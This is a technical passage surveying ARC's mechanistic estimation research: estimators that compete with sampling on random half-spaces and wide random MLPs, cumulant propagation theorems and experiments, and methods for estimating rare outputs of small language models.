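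## Proofs and measurements on random problems

ARC has had most of its success with the matching sampling principle on problems that involve no training. The numbers that define such a problem are random, so there should be no structure for advice to point out, and the estimator gets none. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares this work to the base case of a proof by induction, because every network has random weights when training starts. ARC expects the inductive step, which would follow the weights through training, to be much harder.

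### Random half-spaces

Neyman and colleagues began with a geometry problem about $k$ random arrows $v_1, \dots, v_k$, each of length 1, in $n$-dimensional space. Each arrow defines a half-space, the set of points $x$ with $v_t \cdot x \ge 0$, which lie on the arrow's side of a cut through the centre. The task is to estimate the probability that a random direction lies in all $k$ half-spaces, which is also the probability that a random input activates all $k$ neurons of a one-layer network.

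Sampling means drawing $1/\varepsilon^2$ random directions and testing each against every arrow, which takes about $kn/\varepsilon^2$ operations. A mechanistic estimator has to be at least as accurate in about the same time, on average over the choice of arrows.

Each half-space contains half of all directions, so the presumption of independence gives an estimate of $2^{-k}$. This estimate ignores the angles between the arrows. If two arrows point in similar directions, their half-spaces overlap more than independent ones would.

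To take the angles into account, let $h_t(x)$ be 1 if $x$ lies in the half-space of $v_t$ and 0 otherwise. The probability is then the average of the product $h_1(x) \cdots h_k(x)$, which gets harder to describe with every factor. To keep the description short, the algorithm starts from the constant 1, multiplies by $h_1$, and replaces the result with the polynomial of some low degree $d$ that fits it best. It then multiplies that polynomial by $h_2$, fits again, and continues through $h_k$. Finally, it returns the exact average of the last polynomial.

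Two arrows at an angle of 60 degrees show how this helps. The true probability is 1/3. With $d = 0$ the polynomial is just a constant that halves at each step, so the estimate is 1/4, the same as under independence. With $d = 1$ the first step gives $\tfrac{1}{2} + 0.40\,(v_1 \cdot x)$, if $x$ follows a bell curve in every coordinate. (The length of $x$ does not affect the answer, so this is the same problem.) The second step then gives

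$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{v_1 \cdot v_2}{2\pi} \approx 0.330,$$

because $v_1 \cdot v_2$ is 0.5 at that angle. A straight-line approximation has removed nearly all of the error.

To compete with sampling, the algorithm must set $d$ to the largest whole number for which $n^d \le 1/\varepsilon^2$. In 100 dimensions, with time for 10,000 samples, that means $d = 2$. The algorithm then stores the 5,151 coefficients of a degree-2 polynomial in 100 variables, about half the number of directions that sampling would draw. The hard part was fitting each polynomial fast enough. Neyman and colleagues did this by building the polynomials from Hermite polynomials, a family suited to bell curves, instead of ordinary powers.

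If the arrows come from a distribution that favours some directions, the researchers believed they had a solution only when the distribution is shifted or stretched along a single line. They had no solution for arrows that a learning algorithm has chosen, and didn't know whether that case would need advice.

### Deduction, projection and random products

Gabriel Wu's thesis calls an algorithm of this kind a deduction-projection estimator. It alternates between a deduction step, which carries out one stage of a calculation exactly, and a projection step, which replaces the result with the closest description of some simpler type. Without the projections it would reach the exact answer, but the intermediate descriptions would usually grow too large to handle.

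The thesis also discusses why these estimators don't take any arguments $\pi$. One possible answer is that the researcher has built the arguments into the estimator by choosing which simpler descriptions to use. Each estimator therefore works only on the kind of problem it was designed for, unlike the universal estimator ARC was looking for in 2022.

ARC extended the half-space method to a wider class of problems in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, a post from May 2026. Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, its eight authors, include Christiano, who was still working for the government. The problems all ask for the average over $x$ of a product

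$$M(c, x) = F(c_1, x)\,F(c_2, x) \cdots F(c_k, x),$$

where $F$ is a simple function and chance picks $c_1, \dots, c_k$. For half-spaces, each $c_i$ is an arrow. Random 3-SAT is the earlier problem of counting the assignments that satisfy a formula, with a clause for each $c_i$ and an assignment for $x$. For the permanent, each $c_i$ is a row of the table, $x$ is a way of pairing rows with columns, and $F$ picks out one entry.

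Choosing what to discard at each projection is hard. Suppose the estimator has multiplied the first few factors into a function $g$, and the product of the remaining factors is $f$. The final answer is the average of $f(x)g(x)$, so only the features of $g$ that affect this average matter. The estimator can work out in advance which features these tend to be, because it is given the distribution that the remaining factors come from. It uses this distribution to calculate a table of how strongly the values of $f$ at any two points are correlated. The leading eigenfunctions of this table are the patterns that contribute most to a typical $f$. The estimator keeps the part of $g$ made of those patterns and drops the rest, and the largest dropped eigenvalue limits the error. ARC calls this mechanistic $L^2$ sketching.

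ARC reported that its methods roughly match or beat sampling for half-spaces and random 3-SAT, up to logarithmic factors. They are further behind on permanents of tables filled with random zeros and ones. The general approach also needs problems with a lot of symmetry, because otherwise finding the patterns and projecting onto them takes too long. (Winer found a second method for 3-SAT, based on random walks, which tolerates coefficients of any size as long as their signs are random.)

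In November 2025, Neyman and colleagues listed permanents of tables filled with $+1$ and $-1$ among the problems they had solved. Six months later, ARC described matching sampling on these as trivial, because no two of the products that make up the permanent are correlated. A table with ten rows has 3,628,800 such products, each $+1$ or $-1$. Guessing that they average zero has a mean squared error of 1 in 3,628,800, so the guess is as accurate as 3.6 million samples and takes no computation. The real test is tables of zeros and ones, on which ARC has not matched sampling.

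ARC published the details as internal notes and warned that it might not write them up as a paper for some time. Its work on wide random networks progressed further.

### Wide random networks

In November 2025 Neyman and colleagues had an algorithm for this problem, an experiment comparing it with sampling, and a sketch of a proof. ARC published the work within months, as they had hoped. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gave the full algorithm, theorems and a much larger set of experiments. Winer counts the algorithm among the "crown jewels" of ARC's approach, and the problem later became the basis of a public contest.

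ARC did this work while Christiano was in government, with funding from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the funding in the paper but don't give the amount.

The networks are multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, the simplest standard kind. Each layer multiplies a list of $n$ numbers by a square table of weights and then applies an activation function $\phi$ to every number separately. The usual choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A network with $L$ hidden layers and width $n$ computes

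$$M_\theta(x) = W^{(L+1)}\,\phi\big(W^{(L)} \cdots \phi\big(W^{(2)}\,\phi(W^{(1)}x)\big)\cdots\big).$$

Each weight is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $2/n$, and each input number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The task is to estimate the network's average output over all inputs.

The algorithm receives the weights of one network, and the researchers then average the algorithm's error over many networks. Most theory about random networks instead fixes the input and averages over the weights. Here that average would be zero, because the final weights are as likely to be positive as negative, and the problem would be trivial. The difficulty is finding how the result for one set of weights differs from that average.

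### Cumulants and Hermite expansions

The algorithm never runs the network on an input. It carries a summary of how the numbers inside the network are distributed from one layer to the next, and it writes the summary in cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means. The second-order ones are the variances and covariances, so that

$$\mathbb{E}[XY] = \kappa(X)\,\kappa(Y) + \kappa(X, Y).$$

A third-order cumulant measures how three quantities are related beyond what their means and covariances account for. For example, let $A$ and $B$ be fair coins that land on $+1$ or $-1$, and let $C$ be their product. Any two of them are independent, so all the covariances are zero. But $ABC$ is always 1, and the third-order cumulant $\kappa(A, B, C)$ is 1 too.

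If several quantities jointly follow a bell curve, all their cumulants above the second order are zero, so the higher cumulants describe how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. When the algorithm leaves one out, it treats the quantities as having no relationship of that order.

Activation functions need a different tool, because a function like ReLU has a kink and can't be applied directly to a list of cumulants. Wu and colleagues rewrite it as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which begin $1$, $z$, $z^2 - 1$ and $z^3 - 3z$. For an input with mean 0 and variance 1, the first three terms are

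$$\text{ReLU}(z) \approx 0.40 + 0.50\,z + 0.20\,(z^2 - 1).$$

This gives about 2 at $z = 2$ and about 0 at $z = -2$, both correct, but 0.2 at $z = 0$, where ReLU is 0. For inputs that follow the bell curve, stopping the sum at any point gives the polynomial of that degree with the lowest mean squared error. The algorithm computes a separate expansion for each neuron, using that neuron's estimated mean and variance.

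### From layer to layer

Cumulant propagation tracks cumulants up to a chosen order, $K$. With $K = 2$ it is called covariance propagation, and each layer takes two steps. It starts from the input distribution, in which all means and covariances are 0 and all variances are 1.

The first step multiplies a layer's inputs by its weight matrix $W$. If the inputs have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the results have mean $W\mu$ and covariance matrix $W \Sigma W^\top$. This step is exact apart from any error already in $\mu$ and $\Sigma$.

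The second applies the activation function, and it is where the approximation comes in. The algorithm treats the numbers as if they followed a bell curve with the means and covariances it has just calculated. A neuron with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ then has, after ReLU, the mean

$$\mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma),$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left of a point. A similar formula gives the variance. For the covariance between two neurons, the algorithm multiplies the old covariance by the probability that each neuron is active. If two neurons have a covariance of 0.1 and each is active half the time, their covariance after ReLU is about 0.025.

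After the last layer, the algorithm returns the means of the outputs. With a higher $K$, it also tracks relationships among three or more neurons, and the activation step sums many more terms, one for each way that lower-layer cumulants can combine to link those neurons.

This works for wide networks because of the central limit theorem. Each neuron sums contributions from $n$ neurons in the layer below, and a sum of many weakly related quantities is approximately normally distributed. Higher cumulants therefore shrink as the network gets wider, and each additional order matters less than the last.

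### The correction that made it work

The basic procedure has a flaw that widening the network does not fix. Its rule for covariances keeps only the first term of an infinite series in powers of the covariance. The covariance between two different neurons is typically around $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the later terms are tiny. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink as width grows, so the omitted terms still matter there.

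In a network of width 256 whose neurons have mean 0 and variance 1, two different neurons might have a covariance of 1/16. The first term is then about 0.0156 and the next only 0.0003. For a single neuron's variance after ReLU, the first term is 0.25 and the true value is 0.341, so the short rule underestimates the variance by more than a quarter. That error would be just as large in a network a million neurons wide, and it would affect every later layer.

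Wu and colleagues fix this with what they call power cumulants. They expand the powers of the activation function as well as the function itself. The average of $\text{ReLU}^2$ minus the square of the average of ReLU then gives the variance without an infinite series. The same method works for any higher cumulant in which a neuron appears more than once, such as one with neuron 5 twice and neuron 9 once.

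A second correction applies when $K$ is odd. The algorithm then also tracks one number that summarises the cumulants of order $K+1$. With $K = 1$, for instance, it tracks the average variance as well as the means, because a neuron's mean after ReLU depends on how spread out its input is.

To check whether these corrections mattered, Wu and colleagues removed both and ran the algorithm again on networks with four hidden layers. The error then stopped falling as the networks got wider, which their theory had predicted, and the algorithm could no longer compete with sampling.

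### What the theorems guarantee

With both corrections, the mean squared error is about $1/n^K$ in a wide network. Multiplying the $K$th-order cumulants by the weights takes the most computation. There are $n^K$ of these cumulants, and the multiplication takes about $n^{K+1}$ operations.

Sampling needs $n^K$ runs to reach that error, and each run takes about $n^2$ operations, for a total of about $n^{K+2}$. This makes the algorithm look $n$ times faster, but $K$ has to be a whole number. Someone who needs an error slightly below $1/n^2$ has to use $K = 3$, which takes about $n^4$ operations, and sampling can reach the same error in about as many. So a guarantee that holds for every level of error can only be that the basic algorithm matches sampling.

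That guarantee is Theorem 5.1. It fixes the number of hidden layers and assumes that the activation functions are polynomials. It then says that there is an estimator $\mathbb{G}$ such that, as the width $n$ grows, every output $i$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}(\theta, \varepsilon)_i - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)_i]\big)^2\Big] = O(\varepsilon^2)$$

and the estimator takes time $O(n^2/\varepsilon^2)$, the same as sampling. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ may shrink as the network widens, but no faster than some fixed power of $1/n$, because otherwise $K$ would have to grow without limit.

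Wu and colleagues' factorized version of the algorithm stores the cumulants more compactly, which reduces the number of operations by a factor of $n$ whenever $K$ is at least 3. There are $n^3$ third-order cumulants, but the algorithm's estimates of them are regular enough to fit into three much smaller tables, each with $n$ rows and a number of columns proportional to $n$. Multiplying these tables by the weights takes about $n^3$ operations instead of $n^4$, and the final estimate is exactly the same.

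Theorem 5.2 bounds the factorized version's running time at $O(n/\varepsilon^2)$ when $\varepsilon^2$ is at most about $1/n^2$. Sampling takes $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, so the estimator is faster by a factor of the width, $n$. The condition on $\varepsilon$ is needed because a user who accepts a larger error needs only means and covariances, and the saving doesn't apply to those.

For a given width, the factorized version would need more operations than the basic one if the network were deep enough. Each layer adds new columns to the factorized version's tables, so its operation count grows with the square of the number of layers, while the basic version's grows linearly. With 256 neurons per layer, four hidden layers and $K = 3$, the factorized version still needs fewer operations. The two largest terms in its count add up to about 11 billion, compared with 57 billion for the basic version.

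Both theorems leave out ReLU, which isn't a polynomial, so neither strictly covers the networks in the main experiments. Wu and colleagues believe that with more work they could extend the results to nearly all activation functions in use. Their complete proof is for a simplified algorithm that avoids Hermite expansions and only works with polynomials. They sketch in detail how the proof changes for the algorithm they ran.

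### How well it worked

Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and from 2 to 12 hidden layers, and set $K$ to each value from 1 to 4. They averaged the error over all outputs and five random seeds. To find the true averages, they ran each network on $2^{34}$ (about 17 billion) random inputs, far more than the compute budget of any tested method allowed. They divided every error by the variance of a single run, so that the error of sampling with $N$ inputs is exactly $1/N$.

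At width 256 with two hidden layers, the factorized versions were around 1,000 times better than sampling for the same number of operations. With four hidden layers, the advantage was mostly between 10 and 100 times, and it held across compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. With eight hidden layers, sampling did better once the algorithm tracked fourth-order cumulants.

The largest figure comes from a network with two hidden layers, which is a nearly ideal case because the algorithm is exact for one hidden layer and errors have had little chance to build up. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows like $(L/n)^K$ for depth $L$ and width $n$, and their measurements at width 256 roughly agree. Doubling the depth would then multiply the error by 8 when $K = 3$ and by 16 when $K = 4$, while sampling's error stays the same at any depth. Doubling the width would cancel this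 increase, so they expect the algorithm to beat sampling again at eight layers in a wider network. The algorithm did badly in narrow networks, where tracking more cumulants sometimes made it worse.

Quasi-Monte Carlo methods spread their inputs more evenly than plain random sampling does, and the version that Wu and colleagues tried was up to 10 times better. Using it as the comparison reduces the algorithm's lead at four layers but doesn't eliminate it in general. The results were similar for two other activation functions, GELU and tanh.

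All these comparisons count arithmetic operations in a way that favours the algorithm. Cumulants are highly symmetric (the covariance of $X$ and $Y$ equals that of $Y$ and $X$), so an ideal program would calculate each distinct value once. The existing program repeats much of the work, but Wu and colleagues don't count the repetition. For the most compute-intensive step of the basic version with $K = 4$, in a wide network, they count only 5 of every 32 operations the program performs.

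The algorithm does worse when measured by running time. On modern graphics processors, it still beat sampling for networks with two hidden layers, but ARC says it was often slower otherwise. Most of the time goes on a small share of the operations, which the researchers had programmed inefficiently, and they expect better code to close the gap. That is plausible, since large matrix multiplications make up nearly all the arithmetic and graphics processors do those quickly, but nobody had shown it when the paper came out.

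### Rare events

To test the algorithm on low probability estimation, Wu and colleagues took networks of width 256 with four hidden layers and replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then a probability, which was very small for many of the networks.

Sampling estimates an event's probability $p$ less accurately than always guessing zero when $p$ is below $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of samples. The sampling estimate has a mean squared error of about $p/N$, while guessing zero has a squared error of $p^2$.

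The factorized algorithm with $K = 3$ used about as many operations as $N = 5{,}695$ samples. Its typical error was under 30% of the true probability even for events 100 times rarer than $1/N$, or roughly one in 570,000. It beat every other method in the test until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than $1/N$. For rarer events, no method was much better than guessing zero.

Two of the other methods combined sampling with deduction. One used samples to estimate the mean and variance of the threshold's input, then assumed a bell curve to calculate how often that input exceeds 3. The other also estimated the third cumulant from samples and did better. Cumulant propagation beat both, which suggests that knowing the third cumulant helps and that deducing it from the weights is more accurate than estimating it from samples.

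This is the best evidence so far for ARC's claim that mechanistic estimates would help most with events too rare for sampling to find. But the method stopped being useful at probabilities of around one in 50 million, far above the $10^{-18}$ in Neyman and colleagues' example of a catastrophe. The comparison also left out importance sampling, the standard technique for rare events, which draws more inputs from the regions where the event is likely and then corrects the estimate for the uneven sampling.

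### Training against an estimate

Cumulant propagation can also be used to train networks by gradient descent, because its estimates change smoothly with the weights. Wu and colleagues tried this on distillation, in which a student network learns to copy a teacher. The teacher was a random network of width 16, the student had width 8, and both had four hidden layers.

They treated the two networks as one larger network that receives the same input twice. Covariance propagation then gives the mean and variance of each output and the covariance between the teacher's output $A$ and the student's output $B$, which is enough to calculate the average squared difference:

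$$\mathbb{E}[(A - B)^2] = (\mathbb{E}[A] - \mathbb{E}[B])^2 + \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B).$$

The student learned to imitate the teacher without either network processing an example. Ordinary training with batches of 36 examples, which used similar computation per step, was slightly more efficient over the experiment's 256 steps.

Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. The first is that the algorithm is only reliable on random weights, and the student's weights stop being random as it learns. The second is that errors in mechanistic estimates can accumulate. Sampling errors are random, so they tend to cancel over many steps. A mechanistic estimate has no random noise, but it can be wrong in the same direction at every step. This second problem could persist even if ARC finds a good way to handle trained weights, since any method that leaves things out may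 leave out the same things each time.

### How much of this was new

Christiano and colleagues introduced cumulant propagation in an appendix to their 2022 paper and applied it to circuits that add and multiply. Their simplest version tracked only the means, as the $K = 1$ algorithm does without its corrections. The later work added Hermite expansions to handle activation functions, both corrections, the factorized version and the proof about errors.

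ARC says it found the details that make the algorithm accurate only because it had set itself the goal of beating sampling. The ablation supports this, because the algorithm without the corrections still looks reasonable and returns an answer, and only a comparison with sampling shows that it isn't good enough. The result combines an idea from Christiano's time with a standard that ARC adopted while he was away, though he also worked on the paper.

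Researchers outside ARC had already developed much of the method for $K = 2$. According to Wu and colleagues, Frey and Hinton had formulas for the mean and variance of a ReLU neuron by 1999, Gast and Roth passed means and variances through whole networks in 2018, and Wright and colleagues added covariances in 2024. Fischer and colleagues explained in 2022 how to use higher cumulants in similar networks and trained small image classifiers using cumulants, but they ran and analysed only the version with covariances. ARC extended the method to any order and proved how its error falls with width.

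It is also unclear whether every step of the algorithm counts as mechanistic. GELU and tanh have no convenient formula for their Hermite coefficients, so the program evaluates each function at 100 fixed points and takes a weighted average. Wu and colleagues concede that this is arguably sampling, and they leave the issue for later. Gabriel Wu had already met a similar problem with the covariance of two ReLU neurons, which has no simple exact formula. He argued that numerical methods are harmless in one or two dimensions, where a program can cover essentially the whole range of inputs and doesn't have to assume that unseen cases resemble seen ones. That seems right for these calculations, but it means that whether a method counts as mechanistic depends on the size of the subproblem as well as the type of reasoning.

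### Random networks that remain unsolved

Even for random MLPs, Wu and colleagues do not know how to match sampling in every case. Their theorems assume a fixed depth and a growing width. If the depth grows with the width, the error no longer shrinks. They believe some mechanistic algorithm has an error that, like sampling's, doesn't grow with depth, but they haven't found one. The problem is also open when the width stays fixed and the user wants ever more accurate answers. Tracking more cumulants doesn't solve this, since the higher ones need not be small in a narrow network.

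The results also do not cover weights that are random but related to one another. Neyman and colleagues expected random recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly, to be much harder than MLPs. Such networks can in principle carry out any computation, and reusing the weights makes interesting structure far more likely to arise by chance. An estimator for them would have to handle this structure even though it did not come from training. Neyman and colleagues thought that finding such an estimator might be major progress towards the matching sampling principle in general.

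## Tests on trained networks

ARC has achieved much less on trained networks than on random ones. Its first test on trained networks came a year before the matching sampling principle. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared four ways of estimating how often a small language model produces an output too rare for ordinary sampling to find. The paper came out in October 2024, six months after Christiano left, and later appeared at a conference. Christiano is not an author, but Wu and Hilton credit him with a significant role in advising the project. They don't say whether he gave this advice before or after he joined the government.

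### Rare outputs in small language models

The researchers took three existing transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with one, two and four layers. Each had learned from web text and computer code. A model of this kind reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary, here 48,262 of them, a score called a logit. The researchers always took the token with the highest logit as the output, so all the randomness is in the input. For an input distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and a target token $t$, the task is to estimate

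$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[M(x) = t].$$

The researchers used eight input distributions, with inputs of 21 to 34 tokens. These included hexadecimal strings, pieces of Python code ending in a colon, Spanish words, and text of a person screaming in capital letters. They drew each token independently at random, so the "English" inputs were English words in no sensible order. They developed their methods on four distributions and kept the other four for a final test, which gave similar results.

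To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on $2^{32}$ inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution. They picked 256 target tokens at random from those with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. In two of the hexadecimal cases, fewer than 256 tokens fell in this range, so they used them all. The measured probabilities at the bottom of the range are rough, because a one-in-a-billion token turns up only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

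Each method could run the model about $2^{16}$ (65,536) times per estimate. If a token had a probability of one in 10 million, a sample of that size would contain it less than 1% of the time, so naive sampling would nearly always estimate its probability as zero.

### Searching for the right inputs

Two of the methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a distribution $q$ in place of the original $p$ and correct for the difference:

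$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[M(x) = t] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x) = t]\right].$$

The last factor is 1 when the model outputs the target and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model outputs the target exactly when a particular token comes last, which happens once in a million inputs. If a sampler puts this token last half the time, the model outputs the target in half of the runs. Each of these runs counts as $10^{-6}/0.5$ of a hit, so the average is one in a million, which is the true probability.

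The hard part is finding a good $q$. Independent token gradient importance sampling (ITGIS) adjusts each position in the input separately. It uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token would raise the target's logit at that position, which gives the token a score $s_i(x_i)$. It then draws tokens from

$$q_i(x_i) \propto p_i(x_i)\,e^{s_i(x_i)/T},$$

where $T$ controls how strongly the scores count. If $T$ is 1 and one token scores 2 points more than another, its relative frequency goes up by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. The scores depend on which inputs the method used to measure them, so it works in 256 batches of 256 inputs and updates the scores after each batch.

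ITGIS can miss targets that depend on combinations of tokens. If the model outputs the target only when the last two tokens match, no single token helps much. Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling (MHIS) deals with this by taking a random walk through whole inputs. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a new token there, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that favours inputs on which the target's logit is high. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposals from an algorithm that searches for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. MHIS discards the first third of the walk, which is needed to reach the right kind of input, so it uses 1.5 times the budgeted number of runs.

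### Extrapolating from activations

The other two methods run the model on ordinary random inputs, without searching for ones that produce the target. They fit a description to the model's activations or logits, then calculate how often the model would output the target if the description held for rare cases too. Gaussian logit difference, the simpler method, records how far the target's logit falls below the highest one, assumes that this gap follows a normal distribution, and estimates how often the gap would close.

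Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) is closer to ARC's programme because it uses the presumption of independence. It has five steps:

1. Run the model on 65,536 random inputs and record the 512 numbers from which it calculates its logits.
2. Rescale these lists of numbers so that different directions are uncorrelated.
3. Choose the direction in which the smallest change from the average would make the model output the target.
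4. Split each list into a part $a$ along that direction and a remainder $b$.
5. Treat $a$ and $b$ as independent, combine every $a$ with every $b$, and report the fraction of combinations that give the target.

The last step turns 65,536 real cases into 4.3 billion artificial ones by pairing every value of $a$ with every value of $b$. Suppose the model outputs the target only when $a$ and $b$ are both unusually large, and each is that large in one of every 10,000 inputs. If they are independent, the target has a probability of one in 100 million and is unlikely to appear in any real case. But about 6.6 cases will have a large $a$ and about 6.6 a large $b$, so about 43 of the 4.3 billion combinations will give the target, which is the correct rate of one in 100 million. The program doesn't have to check every combination, because for any $b$ the values of $a$ that give the target form a single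 interval. Once it has sorted the values of $a$, it can count those in the interval quickly.

The method helps only if both parts affect the output. If the output depends on $a$ alone, the artificial cases add no information. In an idealised example with normal distributions, Wu and Hilton calculate that the method needs about $p^{-1/2}$ samples for an event of probability $p$ if both parts matter equally, and about $p^{-5/9}$ if one matters twice as much as the other. For a one-in-a-billion event, that is roughly 32,000 and 100,000 samples respectively.

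### How the methods scored

If the true probability is $p$ and the estimate is $\hat{p}$, the researchers' penalty, known as the Itakura–Saito loss, is

$$\frac{p}{\hat{p}} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat{p}} - 1.$$

A perfect estimate scores 0, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. Several methods often returned zero, which would score infinity, so the researchers first adjusted each method's estimates with a simple formula fitted to the true probabilities of the other tokens. To represent naive sampling, they gave every token the same estimate, using the constant that scored best. The table shows the average penalty over all eight distributions.

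| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant (naive sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian logit difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both search methods did better on average than QLD, which did better than the constant. QLD beat both search methods in only one of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, Spanish words on the one-layer model. QLD's lead over the constant shrank from 0.80 with one layer to 0.46 with four. MHIS was the only method that scored better with four layers than with one, probably because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens. The ranking of the two kinds of method was the same under a second penalty, the squared error of the logarithm.

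This was a discouraging start for ARC, but QLD is far from the estimator ARC wants. It runs the model thousands of times and treats the layers as a black box, then presumes independence once, at the end, without any argument $\pi$ to correct the presumption. When the researchers gave it many more samples, it improved for a while and then levelled off at a worse score than the search methods. More samples would have fixed an uneven split between $a$ and $b$, so the remaining error must come from treating them as independent when they aren't. The experiment therefore shows that an uncorrected presumption of independence isn't good enough for a trained transformer, but it doesn't test whether an argument could correct it.

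Search also has a weakness that didn't show up in the tests on these models. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that scrambles its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, so importance sampling would estimate the probability of that output as zero, even though it is easy to estimate by treating the function's output as random. Search would also fail to find the input that triggers a dangerous model if that input had to contain the prime factors of a huge number.

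Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate would also add little to adversarial training, in which developers already find inputs that cause the bad output and train on them. Developers could lower an estimate from activations without finding any such input, which was the main reason the researchers remained interested in methods like QLD. QLD also needs much less compute when there are many outputs to check, because it uses the same 65,536 runs for every target, whereas the search methods start again for each one.

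The setting is artificial in other ways. Real text does not consist of independent tokens, and a developer worried about one particular token could block it. Wu and Hilton point out that the same framework could cover more serious failures if a second model checked the output, for example for bugs in code, but they did not test this.

In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu of Johns Hopkins University published *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They objected to the formula that adjusts the estimates before scoring, because fitting it requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have for a real model. The objection probably matters most for the search methods, which often found no suitable input for the rarest targets and returned zero. The formula turns those zeros into a sensible small number. Parulekar and Liu proposed a family of penalties that stay finite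 at zero and let the user choose how much more heavily to penalise underestimates than overestimates.

They also criticised QLD's presumption of independence. Rescaling makes the two parts uncorrelated, but they can still be dependent, particularly since language models have some extremely large activations. In practice QLD mostly overestimated the probabilities of rare events. Their alternative starts with a population of activations and keeps those closest to producing the target. It copies these, changes the copies at random, and repeats with a stricter threshold. If a tenth pass the threshold in each of eight rounds, the estimate is $10^{-8}$. The random changes follow a distribution fitted to the model's activations, so the estimate will be wrong if the fit is poor.

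When the penalty treated errors in both directions about equally, the new method beat the best of the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, QLD could do better because it tended to overestimate. A user looking for catastrophic failures might well prefer QLD for this reason, though its advantage would be accidental, since the overestimates come from a false assumption rather than from any sign of danger.

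### Why success on random weights does not carry over

Neither team used cumulant propagation, ARC's most accurate method for wide random networks. That method depends on the weights being random. The guarantee that Wu and colleagues proved covers only the average error over random weights, so the error on any particular network, including a trained one, could still be large.

According to the Alignment Research Center, cumulant propagation would go wrong on trained networks because it leaves out relationships that each involve many neurons. These are too small to matter much in a wide random network, but training can make particular ones large.

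Suppose a network has learned to check whether an even number of four conditions hold, with one neuron for each condition. If the conditions are independent and each holds half the time, any three of the neurons carry no information about the answer, so a version of the algorithm that stops at relationships among three neurons would miss what the network has learned. But tracking every relationship isn't feasible, because a layer of 256 neurons has about 4.3 billion fourth-order cumulants and 280 trillion sixth-order ones, counting every ordering separately. The estimator needs a way to identify the few that training has made important.

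### A trained second layer

ARC's first serious attempt to match sampling on trained weights concerned a network with a single hidden layer. Neyman and colleagues reported partial progress on it in November 2025. The network has $n_0$ inputs, a very wide hidden layer of $n_1$ neurons and one output, with activation functions at the hidden layer and the output. The weights into the hidden layer are random and stay fixed, so training changes only the weights from the hidden layer to the output, $\mathbf{v}$.

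The problem has two parts. First, given an explanation $\pi$, an estimator has to match sampling for every possible $\mathbf{v}$, on average over the random first layer. Second, another algorithm has to produce $\pi$ from a record of the training run, without taking much longer than the training did. This is a small case of the "train and explain" version of the principle.

Neyman and colleagues did not expect cumulant propagation to work here, because the worst choice of $\mathbf{v}$ could make the high-order cumulants the largest. They looked instead at the function $f$ that takes the input to the last number before the final activation function. If they knew the cumulants of $f(x)$, such as its mean and variance, they could work out the average output. They approximate $f$ by a polynomial in the inputs, written in Hermite polynomials, and arrange the coefficients of each degree $d$ in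 a $d$-dimensional table called a tensor. (Having run out of Roman and Greek letters, they named the tensors with a Hebrew one.)

The cumulants of $f(x)$ are then sums of products of entries from these tables. If $f(x) = 3x_1 + 2x_2$, the only table is the list (3, 2). The variance comes from pairing the list with a copy of itself, multiplying matching entries and adding the results, which gives $9 + 4 = 13$. Copies of higher-degree tables can be paired in infinitely many patterns, all of which contribute to the sum.

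The estimator still had to get the tables and add up the sum. It receives the tables as advice, $\pi$, which has enough room for them as long as the hidden layer has more neurons than the number of samples the estimator has to match (more than 10,000 neurons for 10,000 samples). The researchers believed that an algorithm could learn the tables while gradient descent trained the network.

They had not solved the second task. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, there is enough time to approximate the sum by brute force. If it is merely large, the estimator has to identify and skip the patterns that contribute almost nothing, then calculate the rest quickly. They also warned that a finished algorithm's complexity might make it slower than sampling in practice, though it might do better than its guarantee on typical weights.

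This is the clearest example so far of what advice about a trained network could contain, but Neyman and colleagues acknowledge that it is a very limited case. Training here only determines how to combine fixed hidden features, whereas a deep network with every layer trained develops its useful features during training.

### The inductive step

ARC's idea for deeper networks is to update the advice throughout training. Each step of gradient descent changes the weights slightly, and an algorithm changes the advice to match, so that it always lists the complicated relationships the estimator should track. If training began to link four particular neurons, for instance, the algorithm would add that link to the list. ARC calls this update the "inductive step", with random networks as the base case.

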